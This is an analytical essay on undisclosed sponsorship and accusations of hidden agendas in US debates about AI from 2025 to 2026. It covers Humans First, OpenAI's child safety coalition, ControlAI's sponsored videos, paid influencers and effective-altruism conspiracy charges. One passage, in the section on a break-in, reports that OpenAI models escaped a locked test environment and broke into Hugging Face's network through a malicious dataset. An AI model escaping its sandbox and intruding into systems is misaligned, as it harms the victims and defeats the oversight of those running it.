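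In the experiments on fictional candidates, voters gave much lower ratings to a politician who courted another group. Opposing a data center is different because residents can do it without endorsing Kremer, and if they stay away, CoreWeave benefits. Bart Snyder, an Indiana farmer who supports Trump, said in Mickle's *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum*, "If you're against data centers, we'll join forces."

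Indifference to the sponsor has a drawback for an AI safety group, though, because people who know only the group's name have not agreed to its other goals. Spaziani suggested that the "high elites" put their data center on Jeffrey Epstein's island instead, which would solve Kenilworth's problem without making AI safer. Kremer connects the two causes, and has called the data center protests vital because AI could wipe out humanity. But the protesters in Kenilworth had come to oppose a data center, and if Humans First later counted them as supporters of model testing, it could be accused of bait-and-switch.

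### The bus tour

Humans First emphasized data centers even more in the following weeks. In August, *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'* (Parks, 2026) described plans for a bus tour like the ones Kremer had run for the Tea Party. The tour's main argument was that technology companies were making local communities pay for the companies' infrastructure. The article appeared on Fox News, which had published the investigation of the group's left-wing connections only a month earlier.

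By September the tour was causing trouble for the president's party. Semafor's *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* (2026) reported that it would cross states important to the midterm elections, where Republican candidates were caught between Trump's support for data centers and voters' growing opposition. Kremer was a member of the Republican National Committee, which runs the national party. Illinois Times' *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Lincoln* (2026) reported that the tour was in central Illinois on September 25. The accusations had evidently not stopped Humans First from organizing or getting coverage in conservative media.

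### Tailoring, money or opponents

Humans First would have faced accusations of a hidden sponsor whatever it told its audiences. Roytburg (2025) reported that Sacks alleged a billion-dollar EA plot against AI in November 2025, two months before Humans First legally existed. Other opponents of data centers faced similar accusations. In Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who had invested in a huge data center in Utah, claims that two Utah organizations were acting for the Chinese government. Berrien's article links another anti-data-center group to George Soros. Investors and officials who want data centers built have a reason to make such claims about anyone who opposes the projects.

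Humans First could influence how believable the claims were, and money and personnel affected that more than words did. The attacks from the right relied on incorporation papers, a loan, former employers, software and the names of local organizers, rather than on a conflict between what Kremer and McCoy had told their followers. The clearest such conflict, over age verification, appeared in an article by a progressive journalist, and the group's opponents on the right made little use of it.

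If Humans First had kept its two coalitions but raised its first money from small donors and named its founders on its website, Schachtel could still have complained about McCoy but would have had no concealed sponsor to reveal. If it had instead kept the loan and sent everyone the same message, Schachtel could still have called it an EA front. The separate conservative wing added the charge of infiltration, which was probably more damaging among Trump supporters than a complaint about a donor they had never heard of. The choice of messenger therefore made the funding problem worse, while the differences in wording did little harm.

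Much of the essay's reach came from opponents, including Sacks and Musk, who had an interest in spreading it. Without them, it might have stayed largely among the newsletter's readers. The post's view count is a poor measure of the damage to Humans First, because many people who scrolled past it had probably never heard of the group and had no support to withdraw. The group lost Allen, McCoy and its cross-party structure. No known poll or donor figures show a wider loss, and the letter to Trump, the protests and the tour all came afterwards.

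The rebranding was meant to make Kremer's side easier for conservatives to trust, and it may have done so among the people who signed the letter. It could not resolve Schachtel's complaint about who had founded and paid for the group. Kremer told Transformer that Humans First would try to repay its loan from the Center for AI Safety over the next several months. Even then, the names of the center's employees would still be on the incorporation papers.

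## Coalition members and viewers who learn of the sponsor later

Schachtel's essay attacked Humans First for its founders, its left-wing staff and its loan from the Center for AI Safety, so it is hard to tell how much harm the undisclosed sponsor did by itself. The effect of an undisclosed sponsor is easier to isolate in the case of a California coalition. Child safety groups endorsed the coalition's principles, and some left when they learned who was paying for it.

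### A child safety coalition with one funder

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to protect children who use AI chatbots. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents about media and technology, had co-sponsored the bill. Lobbyists for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one.

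On January 9, 2026, the two organizations merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the act would make companies use age assurance, meaning technology that estimates or checks a user's age. It would also stop chatbots from making children emotionally dependent or simulating romances with them, give parents control over their children's use of AI, and ban advertising aimed at children. The announcement's headline included OpenAI's support.

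The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which campaigned for the act, was less open. Three OpenAI lawyers had formed it as a political committee the day before, according to *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026), which retells an investigation by the San Francisco Standard. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the act and was the coalition's only funder.

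In February, e-mails to child safety groups described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the legally required small print on an attached flyer. In March, the coalition's public relations firms stopped asking about the ballot measure and instead asked groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety". The small print no longer appeared, and the coalition's website didn't mention OpenAI. The Standard called the principles "vague but fairly uncontroversial", so a group could endorse them without asking many questions.

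The coalition went public on March 17 with 14 member organizations. Two of them resigned after learning of OpenAI's role, and a third member learned of it only when the Standard called. Zukas doesn't name the two that resigned, and neither do two other accounts of the investigation, Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* and Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*. One nonprofit leader told the Standard that it was "a very grimy feeling". The leader didn't call the e-mails lies but did call them "pretty misleading".

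Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, learned of OpenAI's involvement beforehand and declined to join. Wilkins reports that Golin did not want the company "to write their own rules for how they interact with children". Unlike the anonymous leader, who objected to the concealment, Golin objected to the sponsor itself, and OpenAI could not have resolved that by recruiting more honestly. Groups that shared his objection would have refused an open invitation, so hiding its role gained OpenAI their names for a few weeks at most, followed by news stories about their departure.

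Knowing the sponsor would also have helped the groups judge the policy. In March, the privacy organization EPIC joined other groups in asking OpenAI to withdraw the ballot initiative completely. According to EPIC (2026), they argued that its protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT. A broad call for child safety leaves open whether parents can sue, and a group that knew a defendant in such cases was paying for the campaign would have had a reason to ask. Zukas notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has another interest in the act because he chairs World, which sells a way to verify age, and the act would increase demand for it.

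The connection was never completely secret, since OpenAI had announced its support for the act in January. But an NBC Bay Area report, included in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, described the company as "joining forces" with the coalition, so viewers were unlikely to guess that OpenAI's lawyers had founded it. Tom Lyon, who studies corporate political influence at the University of Michigan, looked at the coalition's website for the Standard and thought it met the "classic definition of astroturfing".

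OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions before publication. It has objected when it suspected others of hiding their funding. In a dispute with nonprofits that criticized its plans to become a for-profit company, OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary complained that they kept dodging the question of "who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

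The coalition lost two of its 14 members and Fairplay's support because of the discovery, but wider damage is harder to identify. The campaign put the ballot measure on hold in February after other groups objected to its contents, so the later resignations can't explain the delay. Common Sense Media kept seeking industry money. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* mentions the resignations alongside Common Sense Media's request for $10 million a year from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to fund an institute for children's AI safety. OpenAI stayed in the debate and no longer needed the coalition to speak for it. On August 28, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom under its own name to support Senate Bill 1119, which covers chatbots and children's safety.

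### Paying creators to warn about extinction

AI safety groups also pay to reach other people's audiences, though more openly. ControlAI is a British nonprofit that works to prevent superintelligence from causing human extinction, according to its *2025 Impact report*. The videos on its own YouTube channel together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One video that it paid another channel to make received 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, a science channel run by the author Hank Green, received 1.8 million.

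ControlAI reports 14 videos in 2025 with creators who together have more than 20 million subscribers. It also reports that people sent more than 160,000 messages to lawmakers in the United States and Britain. It is unclear how many of those people had seen a sponsored video, so the videos' view counts are better evidence of reach than of persuasion.

ControlAI lists these collaborations among its achievements, so anyone who looks can learn of its role, but viewers may know less. When a creator marks a video as a paid promotion, viewers see a notice for the first 10 seconds, according to YouTube's *Add paid product placements, sponsorships & endorsements*. The notice shows that somebody paid but not what the sponsor wants, which viewers learn only if the creator tells them. Published accounts of ControlAI's campaign don't describe the labels on each video.

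Critics easily identified the sponsor. In the video *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, a software professional since the 1980s asks whether SciShow and similar channels are doing public relations for the AI industry. The creator names ControlAI as the sponsor of some of their videos and argues that talk of extinction distracts people from disinformation, unemployment and human rights violations. An essay on fromjason.xyz about Green's AI videos calls the warnings a "regulatory-capture strategy", meaning an attempt to get rules that favor a few rich companies and shut out open-source AI.

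Both critics treat the sponsorship as a clue to motive, but they mainly dispute the message, and they would probably have disliked the SciShow episode even if Green had made it for free. The theory that ControlAI works for the industry also has a weakness, since super PACs backed by Meta and OpenAI attack AI safety groups as "doomers" who hold back American progress, and it would be odd for the companies to pay for both sides. But a warning can help companies that didn't pay for it, and a charge of regulatory capture requires only that it help them.

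Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wanted to show his viewers a variety of views and pointed to other, unsponsored interviews. He wrote of his own opinion, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'", though he added that he was a very optimistic person and took all the views seriously. ControlAI had paid to put its warning on the channel of someone who doubts its main claim. A viewer who trusted the episode because it came from Green might feel misled after learning this, even if the sponsorship was clearly labeled.

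The sponsors tailor their messages mainly by choosing who delivers them. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in Berkeley for experienced creators, required fellows to devote 60% of their content during the program to AI's effects on society, which could mean job losses as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly about AI and work. Her audience is about 70% women and includes many people from the African diaspora. The Future of Life Institute, another AI safety nonprofit, has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on such work.

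A creator who already cared about jobs and keeps talking about them has not misled anyone about her reasons. No report suggests that a funder has used such a creator's audience for a bait-and-switch.

### Influencers paid by the click

In November 2026, Philip Dowdell described a much less open campaign on the other side of the debate. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote articles, most of which were favorable to the AI industry. The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, campaigns on the conduct of AI companies and so has an interest in embarrassing those companies, but it released the data behind the investigation so others can check the result.

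Dowdell followed the links in the posts. Clicking on one usually sent the reader through a tracking address, too quickly to notice, before the article loaded. The address contained a code identifying the influencer and the campaign. Many of the pages the links led to had tags naming Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm, as the source of the visit. More than 8,000 posts used such links, mostly for campaigns unrelated to AI, but at least two dozen campaigns concerned AI.

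An agreement in Urban Legend's web software from December 2023 promised creators a fee for each "conversion", such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. One influencer who had shared over a hundred of these links also invited followers to become paid influencers through the firm. The evidence makes payment likely, but it doesn't prove that anyone paid for a particular post, and the links don't identify the client. Urban Legend declined to comment.

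Most of the posts contained no sign of sponsorship. One was labeled an ad and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Some of the articles the posts promoted also appeared to be paid for. The site Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted articles as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus", so readers who reached those articles could find a disclosure that the influencer's post had left out.

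The campaigns suited a conservative audience. They most often attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" and disloyal to the Trump administration, or defended the administration's policy on AI chips, including Nvidia's sales to China. Only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI. The same pool of influencers thus helped attack OpenAI and promote a group tied to its president, which suggests that the firm had clients with conflicting aims. Some posts linked to articles by Schachtel, the critic of Humans First. Model Republic does not show that Schachtel arranged or knew about the payments.

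Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of a super PAC that also pays for election advertising, approached the other side as well. According to *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies, WIRED found that Build American AI had courted "left-of-center" influencers through marketing firms and placed undisclosed ads on TikTok and Instagram. In one video, described in IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, a creator stood in front of an American flag and talked about how AI helped in her daily life. Some creators refused the work because they disliked its focus on China or didn't want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages.

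Those refusals are the clearest known setback for either influencer campaign, and they came from people who knew about the offer beforehand. No known figures show that followers left after the reports, or that Urban Legend lost a client.

### Who has something to withdraw

| | Child safety coalition | ControlAI's videos | Posts linked to Urban Legend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Small print in February, none in the March e-mails | ControlAI reports the collaborations publicly | Mostly none |
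| Tailoring | A child safety group spoke for an AI company | Science channels carried a warning about extinction | Conservative influencers used conservative reasons |
| Known consequences | Two of 14 members left and Fairplay refused to join | Criticism, but no known loss of support | None known by early December 2026 |

OpenAI was more open with the child safety groups than most of the influencers were with their followers, yet only the coalition is known to have lost supporters. The groups had endorsed it by name and could publicly withdraw, while someone who clicked on a link about chip sales had no endorsement to withdraw and may never have heard of Urban Legend. Model Republic also published its findings less than three weeks before the end of this period, so a reaction may still come.

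Tailoring does not explain the difference either. The Urban Legend campaigns did the most to adapt their arguments to conservatives, and as far as anyone knows they lost nobody. The child safety groups agreed with the coalition's principles and would have had little reason to leave if a parents' organization had been funding it.

### Telling people before or after

A sponsor deciding whether to reveal itself faces a simple trade-off. Let d be the share of potential supporters who would refuse if they knew the sponsor from the start. Let r be the additional share who would leave because the sponsor had hidden, and p the chance that supporters find out. An open sponsor loses d, while a hidden one can expect to lose p × (d + r). Hiding therefore keeps more supporters only when:

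p < d / (d + r)

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of people would refuse an open sponsor and another 30% would leave if they discovered the concealment. Hiding the sponsor then loses fewer people on average if the chance of discovery is below 40%. Child safety groups talk to one another and to reporters, so OpenAI was unlikely to stay hidden. An influencer's followers rarely trace a post back to its sponsor, which may be why undisclosed posts are so common. The formula covers only the sponsor's gains and losses, not the harm to people who would have decided differently had they known the facts.

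Open sponsorship can also draw criticism. OpenAI invited influencers on a trip that they could discuss freely, and some of their followers accused them of "selling out", according to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’*. One participant wrote that she "didn't for one second consider it could be controversial".

In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiments, organizations also lost goodwill when they openly tried to persuade people. The message itself may be weakened less, since the targeted ads that Carrella and colleagues tested kept their advantage despite warnings. If a sponsorship notice works similarly, ControlAI could identify itself at the start of every video without making the videos much less effective.

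But participants in those experiments learned about a campaign's method, and a sponsor's identity may matter more or less. They also learned everything at the time, so the experiments don't measure r, the extra loss when people find out later. In the child safety case, the evidence for r is two resignations and one anonymous leader's complaint about misleading e-mails, and either group might have refused an open invitation from OpenAI anyway.

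An AI safety group should expect p to be high whatever the value of r, because industry-backed opponents already search its incorporation papers and loans. The group also depends on endorsements that other organizations can withdraw. If it named the funder in its first e-mail, it would lose the organizations that object to the funder, but it would lose most of those anyway once an opponent published the name.

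## The hidden-agenda charge against AI safety advocates, 2025 to 2026

Even when an organization names its funder, opponents can still claim that it hides what the money is for. From October 2025, government officials, company executives and writers made this claim about much of the AI safety movement. They disagreed about the hidden purpose. Some suspected profit or a business rival, while others blamed effective altruism.

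### The first accusations

Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, had worked on California's SB 53 and criticized OpenAI's plan to restructure. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The company wanted all his private communications about SB 53, among other things. On October 10, Calvin publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had taken Elon Musk's side in a lawsuit against OpenAI and had not "fully disclosed" its funding (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). He wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors.

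Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. But two critics of a company can agree without one paying the other, and OpenAI offered little evidence that Musk had funded Encode. "He doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him," Calvin wrote, according to The Decoder. Less than a year after the subpoena, OpenAI endorsed an open letter that Encode had helped organize.

On October 14, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei rejected the charge and said he and Vice President JD Vance agreed on making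 AI beneficial.

In November, Sacks extended the accusation to what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk and traced more than $1 billion of their funding to a few EA donors. As Roytburg reported, Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

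The funding map is much better evidence than the poll, since the two countries differ in many ways besides EA funding. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which the billionaires don't talk about. If the donors' money had shaped American opinion, one would expect Americans to share the donors' fears.

Sacks could answer that the groups have learned to talk about jobs. The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes roughly this argument in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. Ng respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organizations that survey the public "to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". He cites a large British study in which warnings about extinction largely failed. Warnings about warfare and the environment worked better, and those about job loss and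 harm to children also moved people to act.

Ng's version of the charge concerns tailoring most directly. Testing messages is normal in politics, and an advocate can believe all the messages tested. But the results are awkward to explain, because opponents can see from the study that advocates went looking for a worry to mention. Ng proposes asking whether a group's position stays consistent or follows whatever currently sways the public. That is a fair question, and a group could prepare for it by publishing its full list of concerns before testing any of them.

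### A break-in, a letter and a resignation

In spring 2026 the Trump administration seemed to become more receptive to fears about AI. Anthropic revealed on April 7 that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described officials who were reconsidering their view that such fears were overstated.

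In mid-July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. The system used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads, then gained wider access and moved through internal systems. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack but didn't know whose model was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI admitted that the model was its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had escaped a locked test environment during an evaluation for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards. OpenAI maintains in a technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

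A week later, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that the Institute for Progress responded to. They wanted tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Notebookcheck. The nonprofits Encode and Guidelight AI Standards organized the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies.

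*The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), from The AI Daily Brief, recounts that critics immediately called the request regulatory capture, virtue signaling or naive about China. Some also asked why the companies needed Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The signers pointed to the need for international coordination, since a company that stops alone may fall behind.

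On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post passed 100 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Lichtenberg (2026) also reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that within about two days, Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Four days after the resignation, Amodei published the essay on pacing.

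### The administration names an enemy

Trump responded on September 14 that efforts to limit AI belonged to a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, adds that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and compared it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the warnings were a "psyop", a coordinated psychological operation, tied to election season and to the threat that open-source models pose to the big companies.

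The Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of EA's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the department's research chief, Emil Michael, called its ideology "dangerous". *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Trump's allies were trying to make Amodei the face of "doomerism".

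Effective altruism (EA) was a convenient target. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which about 70% of effective altruists leaned left. Some of them support open borders, and the movement raises money for farmed animals. Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped launch the movement, writes in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026) that a memo that circulated in the White House summed up EA as "putting shrimp over families". He answers with an estimate that donations through one of the movement's charity evaluators would save more than 340,000 lives.

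The administration and its allies did not agree on a motive. Trump asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies, while Sacks said in 2025 that Anthropic wanted rules that would hurt its competitors. Profit could explain Anthropic's support for rules that would enrich it, without any need for ideology, but it is a poor explanation for supporting rules that would cripple the company. Anthropic could have both financial and ideological motives, but an accuser who can switch between them never has to say what evidence would clear it.

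Tailoring had little to do with this wave of attacks. Coxon and Hubinger warned everyone about extinction openly and at the same time, so the attacks didn't depend on anyone uncovering a private version for conservatives. Advocates can expect a hidden-agenda charge even if they always state their main fear.

### From shared donors to a secret plan

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that Coxon had belonged to the "doomer" movement before joining OpenAI or Anthropic, and had timed his exit with the movement's help. Goertzel granted that Coxon's fears seemed "heartfelt". On October 29 the Stanford Review, a student publication, made a broader case in Wang (2026), *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*.

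Wang argues that the organizers of *Pacing the Frontier* share donors with EA groups and have worked for such groups or attended their events, and that the organizers and their allies in Congress acted within days of the Hugging Face incident. Wang infers from this a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

The funding links are real, but some are weak. Page Hedley of Guidelight was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the convicted cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, but FTX collapsed in 2022, before Hedley worked there. Hedley also advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Encode's supporters are easier to establish because Encode lists them on its website.

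Hedley's personal ties to EA are clearer. He has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at an EA conference in 2016. To link Hedley's colleague Steven Adler to EA, Wang cites Adler's former job at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist. Wang also cites Adler's donation to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group Anthropic funds, but the donation connects Adler with Anthropic's politics more than with EA.

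A shared donor is evidence of a secret plan only if it would be surprising without one. In terms of odds:

odds of a plan after the discovery = odds before × (chance of a shared donor if there is a plan ÷ chance of one if there isn't)

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI safety group is part of a secret plan. If every group in such a plan would have an EA donor, but so would 80% of groups with no such plan, finding an EA donor raises the reader's estimate to only about 12%. Learning about the organizers' careers as well raises it less than one might expect, because people in the same movement naturally meet the same donors.

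A person's ties to effective altruism (EA) also don't show what that person wants. Olvera (2026) writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many members, including some who work on AI safety, don't believe that AI will kill everyone. Some of the groups that protest against AI also attack Coefficient Giving, the movement's main funder. One of them devotes more than 500 words of its political plan to criticizing it, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. These disagreements would have made it hard for a central organizer to direct all these people.

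AI safety advocates used the attack on Hugging Face to promote plans they had made before the attack became public. The timing can look suspicious because Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a bill in response on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development on June 4.

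Wang is right that advocates took advantage of events, as campaigners on most subjects do. But organizers could choose only when to publish a letter, not when OpenAI's models would break into another company. Hugging Face reported the attack before it knew whose models were responsible.

Coxon's resignation is better evidence of coordination. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, points out that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal beforehand. Lambert suspects, without proof, that Coxon also asked safety advocates in group chats to spread the news. He calls the result "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a conspiracy, mainly because nobody involved knew how widely the post would spread.

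Earlier resignations support this view. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar warning and drew 6.1 million views, while Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 and drew about a million. If the EA network could produce 100 million views whenever it wanted, it had good reason to do so then. Lichtenberg suggests that the public had changed, since opposition to data centers became a majority view only in February and March 2026. Lichtenberg also notes that repetition can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. The post's reach is therefore poor evidence for either Coxon's warning or a plot behind it.

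Wang has not yet shown that the organizers concealed their goal. *Pacing the Frontier* states the goal in its title, and its text, which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, has been public since July. Wang also says the signers asked the government to slow down automated AI research, but they asked it to prepare to do so.

| Subject | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Encode and Musk | Encode supported some of Musk's legal arguments | Musk or another competitor was behind Encode's campaigns |
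| *Pacing the Frontier* | Organizers had EA donors, jobs or contacts | They were carrying out a secret EA plan |
| Response to the Hugging Face incident | Advocates and legislators cited it within days | They had planned a campaign around it |
| Coxon's resignation | Coxon arranged press coverage in advance | A network engineered the worldwide reaction |

### The opposite charge

Critics on the left and some safety advocates accuse EA of being too close to the AI companies, and they can cite many of the same facts. Scribner (2026) writes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Coefficient Giving gave OpenAI a reported $30 million in 2017 and that Time found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Amodei has not called himself an effective altruist. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that people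 regard him as a key figure in the movement's early days, although he now denies any link.

The philosopher Émile Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA [effective altruism] organization". In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) warns that the company's stock market launch will bring EA billions of dollars. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that the Silicon Valley elite embraced EA because it justified their wealth and power.

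Within AI safety, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) also argues that the movement is too open to handing the future to AI and that "humanists" should lead instead. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has written that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy AIs. Schachtel treated the center as part of the EA machine, which shows how little an outsider can tell about its director's views from its donors.

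Effective altruism (EA) has been accused both of existing to stop the AI companies and of existing to serve them, and the two accounts cannot both describe the whole movement. EA's early gift of $30 million to one of the companies seems to conflict with the first account, as its members' campaigns for a halt do with the second. Each account fits some effective altruists, since some want to shut down the most advanced work and others joined the companies to make AI safer.

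An advocate with EA connections would need to answer the two charges differently. Cutting ties with Anthropic might reassure Williams but would not persuade Sacks, who objects to the regulation itself. Publishing a complete list of donors would help answer both charges, but only among people who haven't made up their minds.

### Who spread the backlash

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, investigated the accusers in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026, published by Model Republic). He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling EA a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine predated Coxon's resignation and spiked immediately after it.

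Johnston concluded that much of the activity came from overlapping accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and political groups working for the industry. The organizations included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the industry-backed super PAC network Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, which Schachtel had advised. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismissed the fears as industry hype.

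Johnston's method identifies who repeated the charge better than it explains why they did. Because he selected accounts that promoted it, the collection can't show what share of all skeptics had industry ties. One would also expect a simultaneous spike if many independent people had read the same viral post, and the same objection applies to Wang. The Midas Project has an interest in embarrassing AI companies, and Johnston has a personal stake because OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025.

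"The accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets," Johnston writes. Neither side has proved much about motive. The accusers are in a weaker position on coordination, because the administration ran its meme campaign as an organized effort, and Model Republic later found signs that a marketing firm had paid conservative influencers to attack AI companies. Critics of EA can still be right about its donors, even if they were paid.

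### Concern rose, but the party split is missing

The administration doesn't seem to have calmed the public, if that was its aim. Forlini reported on September 23 that opposition to AI appeared to have grown since the attacks began, and cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Johnston cites the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which found that AI had gained more importance to the public in one week than in the previous year.

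Neither result isolates the effect of the attacks. Trump's posts came six days after Coxon's and two days after Amodei's essay, so the polls reflect the warnings as well as the response to them. Concern might have risen further if Trump had said nothing. The 63% is also a single measurement, so it doesn't show a change in opinion. It isn't comparable with the 2023 YouGov poll, which asked whether the risk should be a global priority.

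A national total can also hide a partisan split. Suppose Republicans, Democrats and independents each make up a third of the public. If concern fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by nine in each of the other groups, the national figure would rise by three points, but an advocate who needed support from Republican senators would still be worse off. The backlash Shelton found against television ads makes such a split plausible. No published poll seems to compare concern about AI by party just before and just after the September attacks, so nobody can say whether concern split this way.

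EA's reputation is equally hard to judge. Singer cites The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with the movement's principles support it. But they are a small and unusual group, and the Pentagon was presumably addressing everyone else.

The evidence on lawmakers also consists mostly of statements. Cruz expressed alarm before Trump called the risk a hoax, so his remark is weak evidence of how Republicans behaved afterwards. By late September, many lawmakers had begun calling for regulation, according to Johnston. In November, Trump reached an agreement with China on guardrails, two months after writing that a smart president was guardrail enough. There seems to be no public case of a legislator abandoning an AI safety bill because effective altruists supported it, but a legislator who quietly declined to sponsor one for that reason would leave no public record.

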